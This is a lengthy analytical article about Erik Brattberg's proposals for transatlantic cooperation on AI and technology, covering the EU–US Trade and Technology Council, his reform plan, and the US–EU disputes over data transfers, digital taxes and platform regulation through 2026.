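# Erik Brattberg on US–EU cooperation on AI and emerging technology

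## Brattberg's 2020 agenda for joint technology policy

Erik Brattberg is a Washington analyst of relations between the United States and Europe. In 2020, as director of the Europe Program at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a foreign-policy think tank, he argued in two papers that the United States and the European Union (EU) should write the rules for new technology together, including those for artificial intelligence. He wrote the first, Carnegie's *Europe and AI* (2020), in July with Raluca Csernatoni and Venesa Rugova. The second, *Reinventing Transatlantic Relations on Climate, Democracy, and Technology* (Brattberg, 2020), came out on 23 December, between Joe Biden's election and inauguration, and set out a programme for the new administration.

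He then left for the advisory firm better known as Albright Stonebridge Group, which announced in January 2022 that he had joined its Europe and Eurasia practice (Dentons Global Advisors-ASG, 2022). The firm is paid to advise companies and other organisations on foreign governments and markets. Brattberg guided clients through European policy and regulation, according to DGA Group's *Erik Brattberg*. Such firms mostly keep their client lists private, Kim and Bruggeman (2021) reported for ABC News in *Watchdogs concerned about some Biden appointees' opaque consulting work*, but names become public when an adviser enters government and has to file a disclosure. One former Albright Stonebridge adviser listed Amazon and Microsoft, and the Washington Examiner's *Revolving door* (2021) named the same two companies, along with Lyft and Pfizer, from another appointee's filings. The EU lobbying register,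 as reproduced in LobbyFacts' *Albright Stonebridge Group LLC (ASG)*, also lists a May 2022 meeting on "digital policies" between the firm and the cabinet of Margrethe Vestager, then the European Commission's executive vice-president for digital affairs. These records don't show whom Brattberg himself advised, and both 2020 papers predate the job. The job is still relevant to what he wrote afterwards about EU digital law, because companies like these have a great deal of money at stake in it.

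He has since moved again. The Sofia Forum's *Erik Brattberg* lists his current post as managing partner and co-founder of Brzezinski Global Strategies, a small Washington advisory firm that covers Central, Eastern and Northern Europe. RUSI's *Erik Brattberg* also lists a nonresident senior fellowship at the Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank. According to the Atlantic Council, his subjects there include EU digital policy and Europe's relations with China.

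### US–EU technology relations in 2020

The United States and the EU were at odds over technology when Brattberg wrote. In July 2020 the EU's top court struck down Privacy Shield, which had let companies send personal data from the EU to the United States. France and some other European countries wanted to tax the digital revenues of large, mostly American companies, and the Trump administration threatened to retaliate. It was also lobbying European governments to keep the Chinese supplier Huawei out of their 5G networks. But Brattberg also saw some convergence. The US Justice Department had sued Google over its alleged monopoly. California had passed a privacy law resembling the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has governed personal data in the EU since 2018. The United States had even joined the Global Partnership on AI, an international forum led by France and Canada.

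The EU, meanwhile, had found that its rules could shape how companies behaved outside the EU. Companies adapt to EU law because they want to sell in its large market, and many then find it easier to follow the same rules everywhere. The legal scholar Anu Bradford called this power the "Brussels effect". European leaders combined it with calls for "digital sovereignty", meaning EU control over its own digital rules and infrastructure and less dependence on foreign technology. Much of the contest also took place in standard setting, where governments, companies and engineers agree on technical specifications for products and systems, often in international bodies such as the International Telecommunication Union.

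### *Europe and AI*, July 2020

Brattberg, Csernatoni and Rugova thought Europe led the United States and China in regulation but trailed them in most of the activities being regulated. Their figures for investment in AI in 2016 were €2.4–3.2 billion for Europe, €6.5–9.7 billion for Asia and €12.1–18.6 billion for North America. The EU had 33 "unicorns", startups worth more than $1 billion, compared with 151 in the United States and 83 in China. Europe did better on the number of AI startups, with 769, about 22 percent of the world total and twice China's number. But those firms were split among separate national markets, and the United Kingdom, which had the most, had left the EU in January 2020.

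The Carnegie Endowment paper therefore emphasizes the digital single market, the EU's long-running project to remove national barriers to online services and data. By February 2019, the EU institutions had agreed on 28 of the 30 laws in the original plan, but obstacles to cross-border data flows and 5G networks remained. A company that can reach the whole EU from one base gets more customers and more data and becomes more attractive to investors, benefits that an ethics code does not provide.

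The three authors took the case for rules seriously. European officials hoped that people would prefer AI that respected their rights, that global standards would form around such systems, and that European developers would have a head start because they had built for strict rules early. The authors called the EU's ethical emphasis "a major asset", but they also saw how it could backfire. The GDPR restricts the personal data available for training algorithms, early legal costs could put firms off using AI at all, and rules written before a technology has settled may not achieve their purpose. They advised regulating lightly where the risk is low and perhaps letting companies police themselves there. This is slightly at odds with their argument elsewhere in the paper that self-regulation had failed on privacy and that companies using AI should answer to the law, though sorting uses by risk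 partly reconciles the two positions.

The same weakness led the authors to recommend working with the United States. They reasoned that only the United States or China could conceivably develop AI alone, and that Europe had so few digital giants that cutting itself off from global supply chains and data would hurt it most. They therefore advised the EU to work with Washington and other democracies on common, or at least complementary, AI principles. They also advised it against seeking a "third way" between the United States and China on digital policy and against taking digital sovereignty too far.

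Under the same recommendations, the EU would protect sensitive technologies and treat AI as part of its strategic autonomy, its capacity to act without relying on others. In *Reimagining Transatlantic Relations*, an essay collection published that October, Brattberg and Baer (2020) likewise saw no contradiction between a more autonomous EU and a healthy partnership with Washington. But Brattberg objected to equidistance, in which Europe would keep the United States as far away as China.

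A European sceptic could have objected in 2020 that a joint approach might simply mean weaker rules, since the White House was warning its allies against overregulating AI. Brattberg and his co-authors' answer depended partly on the outcome of the election, because they expected a Democratic administration to engage more actively on digital issues.

Their practical proposal was a transatlantic working group on AI. Its members would come from government, the private sector and civil society, and they would develop new frameworks, standards and ethical guidelines. The talks could also include Japan, whose Social Principles of Human-Centric AI had much in common with the EU's approach to safety, privacy and transparency. The proposal did not specify a chair, a timetable or a way to turn the group's guidelines into law, so the group would be simple to set up but its guidelines could easily be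 ignored.

### The eight recommendations of December 2020

By December 2020, Brattberg could address a president-elect, Joe Biden, who wanted to repair alliances. The new paper drew on three off-the-record workshops that Carnegie and the German Heinrich Böll Foundation had held in September with American and European officials and experts. It covers climate, democracy and technology, and the technology section ends with eight recommendations.

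The one on AI repeats the July proposal almost word for word and then extends it. The EU and the United States should develop "a common, or at least complementary, set of AI principles", which would rest on shared values and inform later legislation on "human-centric and ethical" AI. They should set up the working group, whose membership Brattberg now spelled out as policymakers, regulators, researchers, ethicists, companies and civil society, to work on standards and guidelines for both the development and the use of AI. And they "could also consider" a mutual agreement on AI research and development, like one that Washington had already signed with London. Japan drops out of this item, though it turns up as a partner in several of the others:

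- Create an EU–US Trade and Technology Council early in 2021, with the Commission president and the US vice president in the chair and industry at the table, to align regulation and develop standards.
- Use existing international bodies better, with the United States returning to standard-setting work at the International Telecommunication Union and to talks on digital trade at the World Trade Organization.
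- Settle digital taxation through the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), while European governments hold off on taxes of their own and Washington on tariffs.
- Find a legal basis for data transfers after Privacy Shield, with the United States learning from the GDPR as it works on its own privacy rules.
- Expand joint research through exchanges, visas and data sharing, and avoid putting up "new digital walls" in the name of industrial policy.
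- Coordinate the protection of critical technologies, including export controls and the screening of foreign investments.
- Lead together on 5G, with shared security standards and affordable alternatives to Chinese equipment, and start on 6G.

In the democracy chapter, Brattberg also asked for shared standards on surveillance technology and for limits on selling facial-recognition software and spyware to authoritarian governments.

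Brattberg emphasized technology for three reasons. The first was that several new EU digital laws would take shape during Biden's first years, and laws are easier to influence while they are being drafted. The second was China, because Brattberg thought democracies needed to lead in technology to protect their institutions and keep the internet from fragmenting. The third was that four years of Trump had weakened trust. Progress on technology, climate and democracy could restore some of it and make harder subjects easier to approach later. He therefore told European officials to look first for "concrete wins on small and medium-sized issues" before anyone tried to renegotiate the whole relationship. Recent experience supported this approach. Catherine Ashton, a former EU foreign policy chief, recalled in Brattberg and Baer's collection that the two sides had negotiated over a comprehensive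 trade deal for nearly four years without finishing it, and she expected narrower, sector-specific agreements to come next.

Not every item on the list follows this rule. A research agreement or a working group is a small win, but data transfers and digital taxes were harder to settle. Brattberg called data transfers "a top priority", yet that dispute centred on US government surveillance, one of the most difficult issues in transatlantic policy. Digital taxes affected national budgets. He warned that EU plans on taxation, data protection, antitrust and content moderation could become "a source of friction" even with a friendlier White House. The items most likely to succeed early were also the ones that required nobody to change a law, and it is unclear how much trust such successes could build.

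Few of the individual ideas were new. Brattberg credited the Council to Phil Hogan, a former EU trade commissioner. The European Commission had formally proposed it on 2 December, three weeks before the paper appeared, and the two sides launched it in June 2021. Researchers at the Brookings Institution had urged transatlantic cooperation on AI in June 2020, a month before *Europe and AI*, and the Commission's February white paper on AI had called for cooperation with like-minded countries. Brattberg's contribution was to combine these ideas into one programme, set an order of work, and add a fairly specific proposal for an AI group that would include ethicists and civil society as well as officials.

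### Shared values and compatible rules

The programme rests on the premise that governments with the same democratic values can write compatible rules. Michael Chertoff, US homeland security secretary under George W. Bush, defended this premise in Brattberg and Baer's collection. He argued that American and European views of human rights are fundamentally alike, so their data rules need only be "functionally similar in material respects". He also thought the two sides were moving closer, as Americans were demanding more privacy and France's highest court had just struck down much of a new law on online speech.

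Chertoff's own examples show that this has limits. Some European rules restrict content for being inaccurate or unfair. The "right to be forgotten", for example, lets people have certain information about themselves removed from search results. Chertoff did not want Europe to extend such rules to platforms' operations in the United States, where the First Amendment protects speech. Europe and the United States both value free expression and personal dignity, but they rank them differently. His model for compatible data protection was Privacy Shield, which the EU's top court had struck down less than three months before the essay came out.

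There was a similar gap on AI, where Washington and the European Commission agreed on broad principles but disagreed about how much to make compulsory. In January 2020 the White House issued ten principles for federal agencies, intended to make AI fair, transparent and safe. The Commission's white paper a month later used much the same language, and Washington had also backed the OECD's principles on AI. But the Commission wanted binding requirements for high-risk systems, covering training data, record-keeping, accuracy and human oversight, while the White House mainly wanted to limit regulatory overreach, according to the Carnegie Endowment authors.

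The EU's own experience is perhaps the hardest test of the premise that shared values can align rules. Its member states share a court, a single market and democratic values, but their national AI strategies lacked a common definition of AI, and several governments were considering their own regulations. Brattberg and his co-authors feared this would splinter the market, so they wanted a common EU framework. If shared values could not align the rules of neighbouring countries without EU legislation, they were unlikely to align those of the EU and the United States, which have no common legislature.

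Brattberg's phrase "or at least complementary" allows for some differences between US and EU laws. Two different laws can complement each other if a company can comply with both at once, or if each side accepts the other's safety tests. The second goal requires regulators to give up some control. Brattberg did not specify in his 2020 recommendations which he meant.

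## The Trade and Technology Council: his verdict and his plan to reform it

US and EU leaders launched the Trade and Technology Council (TTC) at a summit in Brussels in June 2021, six months after Brattberg called for one. The secretary of state, the commerce secretary and the trade representative chaired it for the United States, and Margrethe Vestager and the trade commissioner, Valdis Dombrovskis, for the European Commission. They met six times, in Pittsburgh (September 2021), Saclay near Paris (May 2022), College Park in Maryland (December 2022), Luleå in Sweden (May 2023), Washington (January 2024) and Leuven in Belgium (April 2024).

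Officials did the detailed work in ten groups. *Strengthening US–EU cooperation on trade and technology*, a paper by Schneider-Petsinger (2022) for the London think tank Chatham House, listed their subjects: technology standards, clean technology, supply chains, communications security, data and platforms, the misuse of technology, export controls, investment screening, small businesses' use of digital tools, and global trade problems. The groups coordinated policy and did not negotiate treaties, so the Council needed no negotiating mandate or ratification. Schneider-Petsinger also pointed out a drawback of this arrangement, which was that officials could not give way on one subject to gain on another, or hold the other side to the result, as governments can in trade talks.

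In December 2020, Brattberg had proposed a more ambitious council, chaired by the Commission president and the US vice president. The actual Council had five co-chairs of lower rank. Echikson and Lilkov, in *Transatlantic Trade & Technology*, a January 2024 report that drew on interviews in Brussels and Washington, thought the lack of a single leader on each side had fragmented responsibility. Thierry Breton, the EU's internal market commissioner, felt sidelined and ignored the Council. Brattberg had also wanted industry to take part. The Commission set up an online platform and held events, but a business representative complained to Echikson and Lilkov of "lip service". Brattberg had wanted the Council to align regulation too, but the EU kept its new platform laws off the agenda.

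### The June 2024 brief

Two months after the Leuven meeting, Brattberg (2024) judged the Council's impact "mixed" in *Adaptation or Atrophy?*, a policy brief for the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung. He rejected the charge that the Council was only a talk shop, but found that it had mostly failed to produce anything groundbreaking.

From the start, he wrote, the EU hoped for more trade, better access to the American market and joint standards for new technology, while the Biden administration mainly wanted to bring Brussels closer to its position on China. The four goals listed on the US International Trade Administration's web page *U.S.-EU Trade and Technology Council* fit his account, since one is to counter authoritarian influence over digital technology and none concerns market access.

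After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the US and EU imposed sanctions and export controls on Russia on an unprecedented scale. Brattberg cited this as a notable example of what the Council's routine contacts could achieve. Other evidence supports him. Before the Council existed, cooperation on export controls amounted to "grabbing coffee on the sidelines of a Wassenaar meeting", according to Brussels officials quoted in the Institut Montaigne's *Lessons from the TTC for Europe's Foreign Economic Policy* (2025). (The Wassenaar Arrangement is an international agreement on exports of arms and of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses.) Under the Council, the two sides shared information on export licences and jointly added items to the Wassenaar control list. The Council made sure that the officials involved in the sanctions already knew each other,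 but it did not decide the sanctions. As Echikson and Lilkov noted, Washington can impose such measures quickly and alone, while all 27 EU governments have to agree.

Brattberg also credited it with less publicized technical work on 6G, quantum computing and semiconductor supplies. The semiconductor work included an early-warning system for shortages, which helped the Commission monitor the gallium and germanium markets. One European official told the Institut Montaigne that the Commission had learned more from the United States than from Europe's own companies, because the US government can legally compel firms to share such information.

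### The AI roadmap and the code of conduct

The two sides issued a joint roadmap on trustworthy AI and risk management at College Park in December 2022. It outlined work on shared definitions, existing and emerging risks, and technical standards. By the Luleå meeting, experts had agreed on 65 common terms. Without shared definitions of terms such as "bias" and "risk", a developer would struggle to use one test for both markets.

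Brattberg wrote that this work had "advanced a unified transatlantic approach to global AI governance", which is generous. In *The US-EU Trade and Technology Council*, a 2023 paper for the European Policy Centre in Brussels, Rodríguez and Burwell observed that the roadmap praised cooperation on standards without committing either side to anything. They also thought it might have come too late, since the EU was already far along with its AI Act, which would settle in practice what counted as high-risk in Europe. In January 2024, Echikson and Lilkov still found the two sides far apart, with a binding law in the EU and mostly voluntary measures in the United States.

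Later events widened the gap. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued export rules for advanced chips and AI models without coordinating them through the Council. The Institut Montaigne reported that the rules gave ten EU countries easy access to American technology and put the other 17 in a more restricted tier. Trump repealed Biden's order on AI safety on his first day back in office, and his administration withdrew the export rules that May.

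The code of conduct is a weaker item on Brattberg's list. He wrote that a voluntary EU–US code, established within the Council, had "laid the foundation" for the Hiroshima AI process of the G7, the group of seven large advanced economies, but the call for that process came first. G7 leaders made it at their summit of 19–21 May 2023, and Vestager announced the plan for a voluntary code at Luleå on 31 May. The joint statement from Luleå presented the Council's work on generative AI as a complement to the G7 process. The G7 published its own code on 30 October 2023 and described it as building on the OECD's AI principles.

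It also seems that no separate EU–US code appeared. Echikson and Lilkov's January 2024 list of results by working group includes the roadmap but no code, and Brattberg's own bibliography lists only the G7 version. Still, American and European officials were already working together on AI in the Council, and this may have helped them agree on a text in the G7.

### Subsidies, steel and the causes of failure

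The dispute over the Inflation Reduction Act was probably the Council's hardest test. Congress passed the law in August 2022 to subsidise clean energy, and its tax credits for electric cars favoured vehicles made in North America. Many Europeans considered this discriminatory and contrary to World Trade Organization rules. Biden and the Commission president, Ursula von der Leyen, gave the problem to a separate task force, and Breton boycotted the College Park meeting in protest. A few days before that meeting, Biden had promised the French president, Emmanuel Macron, "tweaks" during a visit to the White House. Brattberg (2024) recounted in *Reenergizing transatlantic trade dynamics over the coming years*, an October essay for the Atlantic Council, that European cars later qualified for the credits if customers leased them, but that the two sides never finished an agreement on critical minerals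 that would have eased the problem further. In the June brief he credited personal ties among the co-chairs with helping to contain the quarrel, which may be right, although the main concession came from Biden.

The record on trade was poor as well. Talks on a "green steel club", meant to deal with Chinese overcapacity and the EU's planned carbon charge on imports, ended without agreement. Brattberg thought the Council had at least helped to postpone a fight over Trump-era steel and aluminium tariffs, although Schneider-Petsinger counted those tariffs among the disputes that the two sides had dealt with outside the Council. Brattberg blamed the lack of progress mostly on Washington's turn against free trade, and partly on the EU for having no offer that interested the Americans. *A stronger partner*, from the European Council on Foreign Relations, also attributed the stalemate mostly to American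 unwillingness to bargain. If that is right, changing the Council's format could not have done much for trade.

Brattberg gave three causes for the Council's own faults. The working groups varied in quality and lacked priorities. Ministerial meetings every six months created pressure for quick results on subjects that needed more time. Companies and civil society had so few chances to contribute that many lost interest, even though companies hold much of the knowledge about AI and semiconductors. Brattberg's advisory job gave him a professional interest in this last point, but others made it too. Echikson and Lilkov wrote that the six-monthly meetings produced statements of 60 pages or more and left officials little time to reflect before preparing the next meeting.

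The Institut Montaigne found that the Council's lack of authority to make binding agreements was another cause, one that Brattberg barely discussed. Its interviewees also complained that the European specialists' counterparts were often State Department generalists.

Rodríguez and Burwell had made a related argument in 2023 that explains the record better than Brattberg's three causes do. They thought the Council was best suited to issues that required no change in domestic regulation, but the companies and other outsiders whose support it needed wanted it to tackle domestic rules. Officials could use their existing powers to coordinate export controls and agree on AI vocabulary, but not to rewrite an American subsidy law or a European platform law.

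Other assessments of the Council differed mainly in how much they expected of it. In December 2022 Schneider-Petsinger suggested that its main benefit might be the network of officials, and warned that the Council would quickly lose credibility if it did not deliver by early 2024. Echikson and Lilkov divided opinion into "minimalists", who were satisfied if the two sides kept talking, and "maximalists", who wanted the Council to take on the big disputes. Brattberg judged the Council's record much as the minimalists did, though some of his hopes for its future were closer to those of the maximalists. These experts belonged to a fairly small circle, and Frances Burwell had written a paper with Brattberg in 2023, so their partial agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among strangers would be.

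### The reform plan

Brattberg wanted to keep the Council but change it. In October 2024, a month before the US election, he condensed the June proposals into a plan for a "TTC 2.0".

| June 2024 proposal | Problem it addresses | Kept in October? |
|---|---|---|
| Joint official review, with outside input | Uneven performance | No |
| Reports to the Council from parallel US–EU dialogues and task forces | Poor links between forums | No |
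| Fewer working groups, on subjects such as economic security, AI standards and green industry | Uneven groups, lack of priorities | Yes |
| One ministerial meeting a year, alongside EU–US summits | Pressure for results every six months | Yes, without the link to summits |
| Secretariat of a few officials | Excluded stakeholders, changes of government | Yes |
| Forum for members of Congress and the European Parliament | Subjects that need legislation | No |
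| "Docking station" for partners such as Britain and Japan | Limited reach of a two-party forum | No |
| Separate technology and trade councils | Slower progress on trade than on technology | No |

The proposals that survived match the three causes Brattberg had named. None of them would have given the Council more authority or changed the politics of trade in Washington.

Brattberg had doubts about the secretariat. It could give companies one place to send data and advice and keep work going through a change of government, but it would also add bureaucracy, which might make the Council slower and less flexible. He wanted governments to evaluate the idea carefully first. The October essay recommends the secretariat without this caveat. Echikson and Lilkov wanted to go further and put the Council into law. A handful of officials without a legal mandate would have struggled to sustain the Council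 once one government lost interest.

The legislators' forum came closest to solving the problem Rodríguez and Burwell had identified, because it would have involved lawmakers early. Schneider-Petsinger had suggested a similar "parliamentary component" in 2022 to help the Council survive a hostile president. Brattberg's version could have met alongside the existing Transatlantic Legislators' Dialogue, so it would have been fairly easy to try.

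Under the "docking station" idea, the United States and the EU would first agree and then bring in others. Brattberg suggested inviting Britain as an observer, especially if Labour won the coming election, as it did in July 2024. He cited the AI code of conduct as a precedent for taking the Council's work to the G7, but the code's history offers little support for that idea.

More radically, he suggested splitting the Council in two. A technology council could have worked on AI and standards without waiting for progress on trade, while a trade council dealt with tariffs and Chinese industrial policy. He also imagined the Council as an "economic NATO" that would align subsidies and industrial policies on both sides of the Atlantic. He admitted this would require both governments to compromise more and set domestic politics aside, which they had just failed to do over electric cars. Echikson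 and Lilkov had already called an economic NATO unrealistic. Brattberg seems to have become less enthusiastic about such schemes. In June he thought a proposal by Enrico Letta, a former Italian prime minister, for a "transatlantic single market" deserved serious consideration. In October he still saw great potential in it but called it "far-fetched".

### Two forecasts for a second Trump term

In the June brief, Brattberg saw "a serious risk" that a second Trump administration would treat the Council as a relic of the Biden years and abandon it, preferring to deal with individual European governments. He also doubted that it could mediate in a tariff war, since Trump liked to deal with foreign leaders in person. But he thought some technical work could continue without political direction, especially on digital issues, where the United States would still be struggling with the same problems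 as the EU.

Many people expected the Council to suffer under Trump. Before the election, the American Enterprise Institute's *The Trade and Technology Council RIP* predicted "Demands, not discussion". The forecast came true without any formal decision. Ministers have not met in the Council since Leuven. The European Commission's *Det digitale område i Handels- og Teknologirådet mellem EU og USA*, the Danish version of its page on the Council, has a timeline that, as of March 2025, ended with a stocktaking by senior officials in September 2024. *Trade and Technology Council's Future in Question under Trump* (2025), from the Polish Institute of International Affairs (PISM), expected Washington to ignore the Council rather than spend time formally abolishing such an obscure body. By May 2025 the Institut Montaigne considered it "effectively defunct".

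The tariff war came too, when Trump renewed and strengthened the steel and aluminium tariffs on 10 February 2025 (Atlantic Council, *The art of the transatlantic deal*, 2025). Trump and von der Leyen reached a trade deal at Turnberry in Scotland that July, and the European Parliament approved it in June 2026 by 440 votes to 151 (Stan, *EU passes Turnberry deal, but the tech fight starts now*, 2026). Contacts on trade have continued without the Trade and Technology Council. On 30 November 2026, EU trade ministers spoke by video with the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer (Council of the EU, *Foreign Affairs Council (Trade)*, 2026). So Brattberg was right that Trump would go around the Trade and Technology Council. But on tariffs Washington still dealt with Brussels rather than national capitals, and it could hardly have done otherwise, because the Commission handles trade policy for the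 whole EU.

His more hopeful forecast has been less accurate. Brattberg reasoned that shared problems would push even a Trump administration to cooperate, but so far they have not been enough. The Institut Montaigne reported that officials kept exchanging information about export controls on Russia into the first months of 2025, so some technical work outlasted Biden. But Brattberg had expected cooperation on digital issues to last longest, and the evidence suggests otherwise. Scott (2026), in *The EU and US Can't Agree on Tech — or Trust*, found in August 2026 that the two sides had similar priorities on children's safety online, Google's app store and police access to electronic evidence, but called joint efforts on them "currently non-starters". He blamed a loss of trust, and named Trump's failed attempt to annex Greenland in early 2026 as the turning point for European officials. Quiet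 contacts between regulators may have survived, since many policymakers still say in private that the two sides have more in common on technology than divides them.

The EU may now also be able to work through Congress. In *Can Congress Narrow the Transatlantic Tech Divide?*, Echikson and Bologa (2026) wrote after the November elections that Democratic control of Congress gives the EU more potential partners on technology regulation. Brattberg proposed a legislators' forum in June 2024 that would have given them a regular place to meet, but he left it out in October.

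## Disputes over data transfers, platform rules and AI law

The hardest technology disputes between the United States and the EU are about binding law, and officials dealt with most of them outside the Trade and Technology Council. Brattberg had advised on these disputes before the Council first met.

### Data transfers after Privacy Shield

In December 2020, Brattberg wanted a quick replacement for Privacy Shield because its collapse was disrupting business during a recession. He also argued that adopting its own privacy rules would make the United States more credible in international talks and help it win Europeans' trust.

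The case against Privacy Shield began with a complaint about Facebook by Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner. In its July 2020 judgment, the EU's Court of Justice reasoned as follows:

1. The Commission can allow free transfers of personal data to a country outside the EU only if that country protects the data adequately. The Court had ruled in 2015 that this means protection "essentially equivalent" to the EU's own.
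2. Companies in Privacy Shield promised to follow a set of privacy principles, but the demands of US national security overrode those promises. The Court therefore had to look at American surveillance law.
3. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets US agencies obtain foreigners' communications from American companies. A special court approves the programme each year but not the individual targets. The judges found that neither this law nor the presidential order on surveillance abroad limited collection to what was strictly necessary, as EU law requires.
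4. Europeans had no adequate way to enforce their rights in American courts. Privacy Shield gave them an ombudsperson at the State Department instead, but that official reported to the secretary of state and could not issue binding orders to the intelligence agencies.

A federal version of the GDPR could have restricted what Facebook itself did with people's data, but it would not have resolved the Court's objections unless Washington also changed its surveillance rules. Brattberg's advice on privacy law was reasonable, but it did not address the surveillance problem that led the Court to strike down Privacy Shield.

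The replacement took three years. In October 2022, Biden signed an executive order that limited surveillance to what was necessary and proportionate and created a Data Protection Review Court to hear Europeans' complaints. The Commission approved the new arrangement, the Data Privacy Framework, on 10 July 2023. Companies certify to the US Commerce Department that they follow its privacy principles, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against those that do not. Britain joined through an extension in October 2023, as Brattberg had hoped. More than 3,700 organisations were taking part by November 2026, according to Duball's *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (2026). The framework also eased political tensions for a time. Kenneth Propp, a former legal counsellor at the US mission to the EU, wrote in Fried, Fleck and colleagues' *Transatlantic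 Horizons* (2024) that it had "quieted concerns" about American surveillance.

Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul the framework. He argued that the review court was not independent and that American agencies could still collect data in bulk without prior authorisation. The General Court upheld the framework in September 2025, as Wery (2025) reported in *Transfert de données personnelles vers les États-Unis*. But it assessed American law as it stood in July 2023, so the ruling barely addresses later changes. Latombe appealed to the Court of Justice, which had not ruled by 19 November 2026.

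A second problem arose on 29 June 2026, when the US Supreme Court, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, upheld Trump's dismissal of an FTC commissioner without cause. EU law requires independent oversight of data protection, and the Commission's decision approving the framework refers to the FTC 259 times, according to noyb's *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers*. noyb, the campaign group of Max Schrems, has a stake in the outcome, as its lawyers were drafting another challenge in August. But the EU's data protection regulators were also worried enough to ask the Commission in July to review the framework.

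The officials who run the framework defended it at a conference in November. Alex Greenstein of the US Commerce Department said the FTC could still enforce companies' promises and was obliged to do so, and that most complaints would be settled before reaching it. Louisa Klingvall of the European Commission said the ruling mainly concerned the commercial side of the framework, not government access to data. She added that companies could still use other legal tools, such as standard contractual clauses. Duball reported that the Commission was still assessing the ruling.

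The regulators had asked about the FTC's independence, but Greenstein answered by describing its powers. Klingvall's distinction is sounder but only partly reassuring, because Privacy Shield failed over government access. The review court sits within the Justice Department, and its independence rests on an executive order that a president can change, as noyb pointed out. The 2020 judgment also requires companies that use standard clauses to consider American surveillance.

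The framework therefore got data moving legally again, which was the urgent part of what Brattberg wanted, but it does much less for trust. Congress did not pass a general privacy law to go with it, and American states were still adding to a patchwork of their own laws in the first half of 2026, according to Law360's *Top Privacy And AI Developments Of 2026* (2026). A federal privacy law could give people rights that do not depend on a company's decision to sign up. Europeans would also need Congress to write the surveillance limits and the review court into law, because otherwise they have to trust each new president to keep Biden's order.

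### Digital taxes

For a while, both sides came close to following Brattberg's advice on digital taxes. In October 2021, more than 130 countries agreed in the OECD talks on a two-part plan. The first part would let countries tax a share of the largest companies' profits where their customers are, and the second set a minimum corporate tax of 15 percent. France, Italy, Spain, Austria and Britain promised to drop their digital taxes once the first part took effect, and the United States withdrew the tariffs it had prepared in response.

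Governments then missed their June 2024 deadline for signing a treaty on the first part, and Trump disowned the whole deal on the day he returned to office. In *Transatlantic Relations After Biden's First 100 Days*, Brattberg (2021) had expected the minimum tax to remove the need for digital taxes. He was probably wrong, since a minimum tax sets how much a company pays in total and does little to determine which country gets the money. EU countries began applying the minimum tax in 2024, but France still charges the 3 percent digital tax it introduced in 2019.

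In June 2026, Trump threatened a 100 percent tariff on French wine over that tax, according to *特朗普威胁对欧盟加征巨额报复性关税，为何又是“301调查”？* (冯, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Law360's *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs* reported that he made the same threat against imports from EU countries planning new digital taxes. Brattberg's advice to seek a truce was good, but the truce depended on a treaty that governments never finished.

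### The Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act

The EU's two platform laws were still proposals when Brattberg assessed them in May 2021. The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms to act on reports of illegal content. The largest platforms must also assess and reduce wider risks, such as disinformation, and give researchers access to data. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) applies to a few "gatekeepers", which the Commission identifies mainly by their size and number of EU users. For example, a gatekeeper may not rank its own services above its rivals' or stop app developers from telling customers about cheaper offers elsewhere.

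Brattberg thought the DSA could be "a useful starting point" for talks between American and European regulators about hate speech and disinformation. He expected more trouble from the DMA if people in Congress or the administration came to believe the EU was deliberately targeting large American companies.

Brattberg was right about the Digital Markets Act (DMA). Five of the first six gatekeepers the Commission named in September 2023 were American (Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft), and the sixth, ByteDance, was Chinese. In April 2025, the Commission fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million under the Act. On 23 July 2026, it fined Google €890 million for favouring its own shopping, hotel, transport and sports services in search results and for restricting how app developers could direct customers to offers outside its Play store. Google reportedly had 60 days to comply or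 face further penalties.

Brattberg was too hopeful about the DSA. In December 2025, the Commission fined Elon Musk's platform X €120 million for misleading users with its verification badges, keeping a poor public record of advertisements and obstructing researchers. Although the fine did not require X to remove any posts, many American conservatives regard the DSA as a censorship law. Later that month, the State Department barred Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner, and four other Europeans from the United States, accusing them of pressing platforms to censor Americans. In September 2026, the US government announced it would join Musk's effort to overturn the fine, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*.

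Brattberg's hopes for the DSA depended on an American government that also wanted platforms to do more about disinformation. That was a fair assumption in 2021, but he had reason to see that it might not hold, because in the collection Brattberg edited with Baer, Chertoff had already objected to exporting European content rules.

By 2024, Brattberg gave the Trade and Technology Council some credit for keeping these disputes under control. He wrote that the EU had "repeatedly rebuffed" American requests to discuss the two laws there, but that the Council still let Washington voice its concerns, which "eventually helped forge greater transatlantic alignment" on digital regulation. He gave no example of a rule that either side changed as a result. Antitrust officials met separately in the Joint Technology Competition Policy Dialogue.

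Relations over the two laws were calmer under Biden, but there is another explanation for this. Zhao Yongsheng, an economist in Beijing, told 冯 that the Obama and Biden administrations had a tacit understanding with the EU about its treatment of American technology companies, because they wanted to keep the wider relationship stable. On this view, Biden's restraint was the main reason for the calm, and the Council was one of the places where he exercised it. Events since 2025 fit this explanation better. If the Council had brought the two sides closer on the substance of the laws, some of that agreement should have survived the change of president.

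Trump's White House had threatened tariffs over foreign digital taxes, fines and regulations as early as February 2025. On 21 August, the US and EU published a joint statement setting out the terms of the Turnberry trade deal. They promised to address "unjustified digital trade barriers", and the EU confirmed that it would not adopt network usage fees, which would make large content companies pay for the traffic they send over European networks. The statement does not mention the DSA or the DMA. The Commission maintained that it had kept both laws out of the deal, while American officials continued to call them trade barriers. On 25 August, Trump threatened new tariffs on countries whose digital taxes and rules he considered discriminatory.

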